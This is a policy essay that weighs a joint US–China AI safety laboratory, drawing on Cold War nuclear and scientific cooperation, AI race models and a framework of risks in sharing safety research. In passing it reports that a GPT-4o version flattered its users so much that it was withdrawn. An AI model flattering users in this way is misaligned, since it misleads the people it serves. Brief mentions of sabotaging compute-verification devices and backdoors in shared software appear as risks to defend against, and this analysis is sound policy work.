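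Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union learn the basic idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. China later asked for help as well, and Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, brought the request back from a visit to the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

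In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attributes much of the outcome in such cases to the technology involved. The early locks were so simple that a rival could build its own version once it knew the idea. More complex safety devices require engineers to pass on practical knowledge in person, which takes trust between the two countries' experts and may reveal how the weapon works. AI safety methods could well differ in the same way. Some may be learned from a published paper, while others may require help from people who have spent months working with a particular model.

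### The exchanges that ended in 1999

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped set up the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories. The exchanges grew slowly out of basic science. Chinese physicists toured Los Alamos in 1978, and within a few years some were spending long periods at its particle accelerator, which lay outside the classified areas. From 1984, American laboratories also trained Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material. Five had completed extended visits by July 1994 and went on to build the foundations of China's own nuclear safeguards system.

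The State Department approved a formal programme between the weapons laboratories that same month. In October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of the Chinese weapons programme, where their hosts proposed work on lasers, shock waves, computational physics and the protection of nuclear materials. That week, without Hecker's knowledge, China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur as part of its work towards a more advanced warhead. Cooperation evidently went on alongside the arms programme without slowing it.

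The State Department limited the exchanges to non-proliferation and safeguards. Officials from six agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, checked that every contact fitted American policy towards China, so the exchanges had almost no insulation from that policy. Hecker complains that these controls made the Americans lose the ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists. Much of the Chinese side also had little interest in the permitted topics. The former head of the academy that designs China's weapons later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on controlling nuclear material and related tasks.

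Joint projects began in 1997, after workshops to find common interests. The most important result was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where scientists from both countries showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. The programme ended within a year of the demonstration.

In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox began the investigation that ended the collaboration. It first examined whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, then broadened its work to the weapons laboratories because a Chinese informant had shown in 1995 that Beijing held detailed information on an American warhead. The resulting Cox Report accused China of stealing the designs of the most advanced American nuclear weapons. The press concentrated on Los Alamos, and Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there who was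 never charged with espionage, spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that spying had given China classified information and had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel also said that laboratory contacts might be valuable for safety and non-proliferation, and urged a separate assessment of them before the government drew conclusions. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for much of the period and is hardly a neutral judge, maintains that nobody has proved the accusations about the laboratory. But the panel's advice lends credibility to his main point, that the government damaged the exchanges in response to the espionage without establishing that they were to blame.

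Both sides then made a restart difficult. American agencies discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. When the department offered to resume relations in late 2003, the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Washington would agree to call it legal, but not mutually beneficial. The Cox Report had also humiliated Chinese scientists, since many people in China now believed the scientists had stolen their achievements, and the general wouldn't give way.

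Some contacts survived or recovered. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, and a committee of the US National Academies both kept meeting with Chinese weapons experts. The American nuclear regulator continued to work with its Chinese counterpart on civilian power stations. From 2005 the American laboratories again ran projects with China's civilian nuclear institutes and helped to secure radioactive materials near the sites of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The weapons scientists mostly stayed out of these projects, and the original exchange has never resumed.

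### Comparing the cases

The times in the table run from the first serious proposal or approval to when the body or its joint work could begin, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Set-up time | What rivals shared | Distance from weapons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA | Over 6 years | Staff, models, published research | Far, with no secret work | Survived the loss of US government money; lost Britain |
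| CERN and Russia | About 4 years for CERN itself | Experiments, data, staff | Far | Cooperation agreement lapsed in 2024 |
| ITER | 21 years | Components and engineering knowledge | Fairly far | Russia remains; the reactor is many years late |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 8 months | Access to test sites, measurements | Inside the weapons programmes | Completed; treaty in force in 1990 |
| Nuclear locks, US and Soviet Union | No institution | A basic idea | Part of the weapon | Idea passed on; China's later request failed |
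| US–China laboratory exchanges | 3 years from approval to joint projects | Ways to protect nuclear material | Weapons laboratories, safer subjects | Stopped in 1999 |

Peaceful subjects clearly help protect joint research, but less than one might expect. George Keyworth, who ended the White House's support for IIASA in 1982, had previously led the physics division at Los Alamos. He had met Chinese weapons scientists in Shanghai in 1980, and he returned to China on an official visit in 1983. The Reagan administration wouldn't pay for ecological models shared with Soviet researchers, yet it let Chinese physicists work at an American weapons laboratory. Washington's bad relations with Moscow and good relations with Beijing seem to have mattered more than what the scientists were studying.

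Most of the damage to joint projects also came from political events that had little to do with them, such as martial law in Poland, the quarrel over satellite launches and the invasion of Ukraine. A laboratory can't prevent events like these by choosing its subjects carefully, but it can have another member organisation ready to step in, as the Americans at IIASA eventually did, and keep some channels outside government control.

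IIASA's other members were equally important. McDonald thinks the institute would have been much less likely to survive the 1980s with only two members, whatever its legal form. The US–China exchanges had nobody else to keep them going once both governments lost interest. This is a good reason to include other countries in an AI laboratory from the start, even if only US and Chinese cooperation is really in doubt.

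### How much the cases can prove

Six cases are too few to separate the causes. IIASA had many members, non-governmental status, harmless subjects and a well-connected Soviet chairman, and any of these might have saved it. McDonald suggests that the Cold War's division into two blocs may have made politics more predictable than before or afterwards, which would make the institute's success harder to repeat.

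Institutions that survive also leave better records. They have archives, anniversaries and former staff who want to tell the story, while a laboratory that never opened may leave only a few memos. In *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the American research organisation CNA tries to avoid this bias by choosing cases of nuclear cooperation with different outcomes. They include President Eisenhower's failed Open Skies proposal of 1955, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and the halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961. Researchers need a similar study of scientific institutions that includes proposals nobody adopted.

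The best accounts come from insiders. McDonald worked at IIASA and relied mainly on American documents, while Hecker spent years promoting the exchanges whose loss he regrets. Important evidence also remains classified. Some people who have seen the file on Soviet misuse of IIASA say it fully justified the US withdrawal, and others call it an embarrassment to the intelligence services.

Finally, governments owned nearly everything that mattered in the nuclear cases. The United States and the Soviet Union could open their test sites to each other in 1988 because they owned the sites and the bombs and employed most of the experts. IIASA's researchers also never needed a private firm's permission to study its most valuable product. The most advanced AI models, however, belong to companies, which employ many of the people who understand them and compete with one another inside each country. Even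 if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, they would still have to negotiate access with these companies.

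## The case for separating some safety research from the race

IIASA's survival is good evidence that rivals can sustain a joint institution, but it doesn't give them a reason to want one for AI. The case for an AI institution rests on five premises:

1. Safety knowledge benefits all countries, and they spend too little on it.
2. Rivalry leads states and companies to do less safety research, or to hide the results.
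3. Countries can share some of this research without harming their own security.
4. An international body would add to what companies and governments already do.
5. Its results would change what developers or governments decide.

The argument depends on all five. If an international body added nothing, governments would do better to spend the money at home. If nobody acted on its results, even excellent research would not reduce the danger.

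### Which safety results are public goods

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as worldwide examples. Markets provide too little of such goods because of free riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it.

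Suppose a $10 billion research programme would make a global AI accident less likely, and that this lower risk is worth $6 billion to each of three countries. The total benefit would be $18 billion, but a country that paid for the programme alone would lose $4 billion. If the three split the cost equally, each would gain about $2.7 billion. Each would gain even more if the other two paid, so the programme may never start.

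Now suppose one of the three is much larger and values the programme at $12 billion. It would pay for everything, and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes be in this position. The United States and China both have a great deal to lose from an AI disaster, so free riding is a weaker argument for joint funding when either could easily afford the research alone.

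Much of what people call AI safety is a private or club good rather than a public one. Computers and skilled researchers are private goods, since a chip that is busy with one experiment can't run another. Any number of developers can use the same testing method at once, but a company can keep the method secret. Until somebody publishes it, the method is what economists call a club good, like a journal that only subscribers can read. The absence of a disaster is a public good from the start, because a company that stops its model from helping someone cause an epidemic protects even people who have never bought anything from it.

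One practical test for which safety research to separate from the race is whether a developer could charge customers for the result. Businesses will pay for an AI agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email, so developers have a commercial reason to work on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers have much less reason to prevent harm to strangers, especially where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Hardly any ordinary customers want a way to check how much computing power a Chinese or American training run used.

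The case for joint work also depends on how countries' efforts combine, and it is stronger for monitoring and testing standards than for a breakthrough that one rich country could fund alone. If a single team found a way to prove that an AI system will behave as intended, everyone could use the method, and the best-funded team would be the most likely to find it. Basic monitoring is more like disease surveillance, where the country that does it worst can endanger all the others. Common testing standards need wide participation because developers might otherwise move to places with easier tests.

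There is little evidence on whether countries spend too little on AI safety research. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of staff at the leading companies and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio proposed global funds for safety and verification research, which they wanted to grow to equal a third of AI research and development (Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). Their statement includes no calculation to support that target.

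Any total would also depend on what counts as safety. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms among the work that is separable from making AI more capable. They consider reliability improvements and much research on aligning AI with human intentions closely tied to capability, and companies already fund much of that work. The premise is therefore most convincing for tests, incident data, verification and protection against harm to outsiders, and much less so for AI safety as a whole.

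### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical version of the claim that rivalry reduces safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some upper limit. It then chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

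The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

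Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and their enmity is 1. If the stronger team took full precautions, the weaker one could win with any safety level below 0.8. The stronger team therefore cuts its precautions, the weaker team responds, and this continues until the stronger team's safety level reaches 0.2. Its score, which is capability minus safety level, is then 0.6, and the weaker team could only match that by taking no precautions at all. The stronger team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

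With an enmity of 0.5, the stronger team can stop cutting safety at a level of 0.4. Its rival could still win by going below 0.2, but winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, because the winner has a 40% chance of success and the loser values that success half as much as its own. The rival therefore gains nothing by cutting safety further, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

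The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities between 0 and 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

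Disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of one another's capabilities. A team that can't see its rivals' progress only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting its precautions a little, but a team that sees a rival just behind it knows it must cut them a lot to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared discoveries as ways to reduce enmity, but regular contact may also show rivals how close they are. In the two-team case of their model, a laboratory that halved enmity and revealed every capability would still reduce the risk of disaster, but only from 50% to 42%.

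The model leaves out a lot. It assumes one winner and one decision, and in it a company can't lose customers through a small accident along the way. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, so it doesn't include research that reduces the delay, which is what a joint laboratory would try to produce. The model is a good explanation of why a team that worries about disaster might still neglect safety, but governments can't use it to estimate how much a laboratory would help.

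### What companies and players do

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends this kind of model. In it, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they spend a larger share on speed as more companies enter. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster caused by a rival's AGI, so it might as well try to win.

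In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate rivalry from free riding. Three laboratories compete to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. They take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that did the best for all three. They race partly because each wants the commercial prize, and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates.

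The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. Many of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. They suggest that the argument's first two premises both matter, and that solving free riding alone would leave much of the race in place.

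There is also some direct evidence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. In it, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if others did so. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of this change. But companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found, including a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

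*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on 338 people, who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end of the game, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

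The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent mattered more, as players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and tended to take more risks when they were behind. This result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, and a player in a short game has far less at stake than the head of an AI company. Still, it is what one would expect if rivalry itself makes people less careful.

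Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. The leading companies also remain interested in safety. When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But they supported slowing down together, which is consistent with none of them wanting to do it alone.

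The evidence that rivals hide safety results is weaker. Blomquist and colleagues expect some governments to keep useful tools private to preserve a lead, but they note that AI safety researchers have usually published their papers and code openly. American and Chinese safety researchers also continued to write papers together through 2022. Companies keep their newest models secret, but that doesn't show that they hide ways to make models safer.

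A bigger problem for the proposal is that nearly all this evidence concerns companies, and the ones Brundage describes are rivals within the English-speaking West. An institution insulated from the rivalry between the United States and China would not stop OpenAI competing with Anthropic. But its researchers would have no product to release, so they wouldn't have to choose between another month of testing and keeping up with a rival's launch date. That advantage would remain whether the rival was in Beijing or San Francisco. The rivalry between states matters more as an obstacle to joint research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would divert resources from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

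### When safer technology tempts rivals to go faster

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, which offsets some of the safety benefit. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that the same can happen in a technology race between states. If competitors have been holding back their riskiest technology, making it safer may lead them to use it, so the danger may fall less than expected or even rise.

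In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. At each stage a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that hurts both states. In one example, one state is ahead and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, both states wait, at least until the one behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster.

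Once both states are using the dangerous version, though, any further improvement reduces the total risk. Bitter enemies reach this point sooner because they are willing to accept more danger. So shared safety research may be more useful between hostile rivals than between cautious ones. Its value also depends on the application. American and Chinese companies are already releasing very capable models, and better tests for these would probably help. But Stafford and colleagues note that the major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. A method that made such weapons somewhat more reliable could persuade a general to use them.

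In a simple illustrative model, total risk equals speed multiplied by the risk per unit of speed. A country moving at a speed of 5, with a 2% risk per unit, faces a total risk of 10%. If a shared method halves the risk per unit to 1%, the country would have to double its speed to cancel the safety gain.

| Speed after sharing | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 5 (unchanged) | 5% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 10 (doubled) | 10% |
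| 12 | 12% |

A method that halves the risk per unit of speed reduces total risk only if speed less than doubles. Smaller improvements are much easier to cancel. If the method removed only a tenth of the risk per unit, an 11% increase in speed would cancel the gain, but if it removed nine-tenths, that would take a tenfold increase. Stafford and colleagues therefore advise researchers that it may sometimes be better to wait to share results until they reduce the danger substantially.

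In Gan's model, a developer that is already racing couldn't double its speed just by reallocating its computing power. A laboratory at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety, and the remaining 45% to serve customers. By Gan's formula, if it stopped serving customers and gave their share to capability research, it would finish in about 14.6 months instead of 18, which is only 23% faster. But a developer can take more risk in other ways, such as testing for less time or letting AI agents do more without supervision. If Brundage is right that better procedures partly explain the shorter tests, companies have already used some of their progress in safety to release models earlier.

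The racing experiment is slightly reassuring on this point. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 60% as when it was 90%. If developers respond as little to the level of danger, a safer method won't lead them to go much faster.

A newer model is also more hopeful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies whose technology is safe as long as it doesn't get ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. The faster that research advances, the more the companies can profit from keeping pace with it, and the wider the range of conditions in which they restrain themselves. But a race remains a possible outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies possibly could. Restraint is also harder to sustain if the companies can hide their latest capabilities for a while, since one could build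 up a lead before the other notices.

This conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals increased the danger. Its teams choose once and can't respond to each other, while in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, companies can watch each other and speed up or slow down at any time. The newer assumption seems more realistic for the United States and China, which will compete for years.

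The two models also differ in that safety research reduces the danger of taking a risk in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it extends the range in which nobody needs to take one. A joint institution would want its research to have the second effect as far as possible. Tests that identify where the danger begins are probably better for this purpose than methods that make a risky system slightly less risky, because developers need to know where the limit is to stay within it.

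In the same collection as Brundage's essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when states may badly misjudge each other. She thinks faster development could be safer if it were also more open. On this view, some of the extra speed in the illustration would do no harm. But the argument depends heavily on openness, and countries that are racing have good reasons to be secretive.

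### What would defeat the other premises

The proposal depends on countries being able to safely share safety research that matters. Finding one harmless testing protocol would show only that they can share something. They could not safely share important research if every important result either made AI much more capable or gave a rival something to exploit, whether through publication or a leak. Blomquist and colleagues' own list gives reason for doubt, since organisational measures such as incident reporting are easy to separate from capability while alignment research is not.

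An international body would add nothing if it only relocated existing research. If it opened with $100 million a year and hired mostly from companies' safety teams, and the companies then cut their own safety budgets by the same amount, the total amount of research would not grow. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a public good carries a related risk. Companies that must pay for research and then give away the results may do less of it, and treating safety as everyone's duty can weaken the responsibility of the few firms that build the most advanced systems. The case for an international body would also fail if national bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI could produce the same results and persuade rivals to trust them.

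Governments could instead subsidise developers directly, but the benefits are also uncertain. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. Subsidising a developer that is only a little more careful than its competitors can often do harm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a government-sponsored AI project that put safety first might lead private competitors to be more cautious, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. But such a project would have to build advanced AI itself, which the United States and China are unlikely to do together.

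The premise that results would change decisions is false if the results come too late, or if developers and governments would have done the same thing without them. Before paying for a project, a funder can ask which decision it might change and who would make it. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. If a joint laboratory developed a better test for dangerous behaviour, for example, auditors could adopt it, and a company might then delay a release or fix the model before releasing it.

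Better audits wouldn't necessarily slow the race. The accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model each laboratory would still gain as much as before from going faster. Even if every laboratory in the model raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under the common rule on research. These numbers depend on the scenario, but the gap is so large that governments would be unwise to treat shared research as a substitute for agreeing on pace.

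*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if both countries gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards for winning the race are high, though, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries. A joint laboratory could supply part of what the leader offers, but publishing everything unconditionally would leave the leader with less to trade.

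## Which safety research rivals could share

A joint laboratory could keep the United States and China as members only if its research gave neither of them much to fear from the other. Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of safety research meet that condition. They name four risks of working with a rival:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. A government may want more capable AI and still object to sharing it.
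- It could help the rival in particular, through the results or through the knowledge and equipment that partners share along the way.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. To estimate how badly an AI-assisted cyberattack would damage a country's networks, for example, researchers need to know a lot about those networks.
- It could give a partner an opening for sabotage, such as a backdoor in shared software.

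A leading country might agree to make discoveries jointly with its rival but refuse to share what it already knows, because only the sharing would shrink its lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. A joint result that moves both countries forward by a month leaves the lead unchanged. If American researchers had already found that result in secret, sharing it would move only China forward and cut the lead to five months.

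### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues assessed these risks in four areas where international cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters. Verification research is the study of ways to check claims about an AI system or a computing site. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common format for reporting accidents. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The table gives their ratings and the main reason for each.

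| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival in particular | Exposed secrets | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and doesn't improve it | Minimal: partners can limit checks to properties they all know in advance | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may reveal their design | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a way to fake compliance |
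| Protocols | Minimal: they codify existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they all know | Minimal: partners can leave out security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes use standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capability research, but it doesn't depend on them | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools too, but its partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe their existing systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with software |
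| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: tests may include ways to get more out of a model, with little effect on the frontier | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn those techniques | Moderate: tests for weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a partner access to a model |

They conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the harder two.

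The ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure how often joint projects leak, and they left the benefits of cooperation to later research. A low risk rating therefore means that joint work would probably do little harm, though it might not be useful either. All 22 researchers worked at European or North American institutions, and Chinese officials might rate some areas differently. For example, a country that buys chips might see a chip that reports how it is used as a spying device, even if the country that designs it considers the reporting a modest precaution.

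The ratings also mostly describe the safest version of each area. Verification is rated "minimal" for capability risk partly because partners can avoid methods that might uncover new properties of a model. Evaluations vary even more. Researchers can test whether a model invents facts or shows bias without knowing any state secrets, but they may need some to test whether it could help build a weapon. An institution would do better to assess each project against the four risks than to approve or reject a whole area.

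Protocols have the lowest ratings, but they add little to the case for a joint laboratory, because codifying what people already know isn't new research. They can still be very useful. If countries agreed on what counts as an AI incident, for example, they could compare their records. Both sides also have existing work to build on. A think tank under China's industry ministry published safety commitments in 2024 that 17 Chinese companies signed, and developers elsewhere have written their own safety frameworks. But diplomats and standards bodies can do most of this work. Of the two easier areas, only verification clearly needs scientists, computers and years of experiments.

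### Leaks and sabotage

Verification is rated low-risk largely because partners can decide beforehand what a check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish it from assessment, which is done to learn something new. Working out what data a model was trained on is assessment. If a developer hands over a model and a dataset and claims to have trained the model on that dataset, checking the claim is verification.

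They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over one another's territory to take pictures. The aircraft may use only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knows in advance how much the pictures can show. The country being photographed may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

It's harder to limit what partners learn while developing the check than what they learn from its results. Suppose a joint team designs a device that records how much computing power a training run uses. Nobody would learn how to build a better model from the final figure. But the engineers may need to know a chip's design in detail to connect the device to it, and inspectors who visit the data centre may see its security systems. An engineer working for one government could also hide a flaw that makes that government's chips report too little computing power.

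Bucknall and colleagues suggest partial remedies. Some proposed devices would work with any make of chip, so their designers would need to know less about each chip. To deter sabotage, the team could publish its designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. That should work fairly well for software, but a sound hardware design doesn't prevent someone from altering the device in the factory. Each side would probably want to take random samples apart or build its own version. The two sides could then measure the same training run with both versions and compare the readings, much as American and Soviet scientists measured the same nuclear explosions in 1988. If they trained an open model for the purpose, the comparison would reveal very little sensitive information.

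Bucknall and colleagues expect rivals to be more likely to trust and use verification methods they develop together than ones each designs alone. This gives them a reason to accept these risks, since a verification method is of little use if only its inventor trusts it. The case for joint work is weaker in most other areas, because a safety technique that makes a model more reliable works equally well whoever invented it.

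A shared computing centre would be easy to justify for large safety experiments, but a member could use the same machines to develop something harmful. Partners would have some chance of noticing, so a rival would be foolish to build a powerful system there in secret. Software for running tests is much safer to share. National institutes have already used two such packages, the British government's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, in a joint exercise.

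Sharing evaluation methods can also reveal ways to improve a model's performance. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers try to get the best performance they can out of it, and product teams may be able to use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since written the instruction into their systems. A good test for dangerous abilities also gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

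*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement from a meeting of more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 11 countries, makes a similar distinction. A country may gain by warning others that a new system could help criminals, but the methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. A joint laboratory could publish the warning and withhold the method, but then other scientists could not repeat the test, which would weaken the main advantage of an independent body. It would be better to choose tests that don't need such secrecy.

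Technology may help with access to models. The statement's successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), describes an ideal arrangement in which testers can't see a model's parameters and its developer can't see which tests they run. The necessary methods exist, but companies haven't yet fully adopted them.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

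Some safety research has capability externalities, meaning that it also makes AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on a measure of safety. The researcher can raise only that score, or raise it along with the model's general abilities. Both count as progress on the measure, but the second has a much less clear effect on overall safety, because a more capable model can do more harm as well as more good.

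Suppose a model refuses 60% of dangerous requests and solves 50% of a set of programming problems. Methods A and B both raise refusals to 80%, but method A leaves the programming score at 50%, while method B raises it to 65%. A laboratory that measured only refusals would consider the methods equally good and miss method B's side effect.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety research that can also make models more capable. A model writes several answers to a request, and people say which they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to make it more likely to produce what "human raters would judge as helpful" (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). A safety researcher can use the method to teach a model to be honest or to refuse to help with a crime. But people also prefer answers that are correct and well written, and *X-Risk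 Analysis for AI Research* notes that users prefer smarter models.

*The Expertise Problem* (2022), which studies how models can learn from specialists' feedback, gives safety as its motive but acknowledges that the work may also add to capabilities. It aims to improve RLHF on tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and commercial developers have many such tasks.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests with general abilities across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the tests rose closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A laboratory that took its goals from these tests could spend much of its budget on making AI more capable without intending to. Truthfulness, for example, is too broad a goal. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, which makes it more capable, or by becoming more honest about what it doesn't know. Rivals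 could more easily share the second kind of progress.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends measuring a new method's effect on both safety and general ability. A joint laboratory could require this test on a small open model before approving a large project. The method may behave differently on a larger model, but the results would give members some evidence to debate.

Even so, a modest side effect from a joint laboratory with a few hundred researchers would probably change the overall pace of AI progress very little, because companies already spend enormous sums on capabilities. RLHF is also widely published, so rivals who studied it together would give away much less than they would have when it was new. The laboratory's side effects seem more likely to cause political trouble than a sudden jump in what AI can do.

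### Interpretability, alignment and data filters

Bucknall and colleagues don't rate interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend). The next table extends their framework by applying its four risks to both fields and to filters that remove dangerous material from training data. The ratings rest on the reasoning that follows, and Bucknall and colleagues might well disagree with some of them.

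| Field | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival in particular | Exposed secrets | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of open models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Interpretability of closed models | Minimal to moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Alignment theory | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| New training methods for alignment | Moderate to high | Moderate | Minimal on open models | Minimal to moderate |
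| Filters for training data | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The risk of sharing interpretability research depends mostly on whose model the researchers study. Partners who examine an open model together reveal only their methods. To study a closed model, they would need its parameters, which are what its developer most wants to protect, and a rival that stole one copy would have the entire system.

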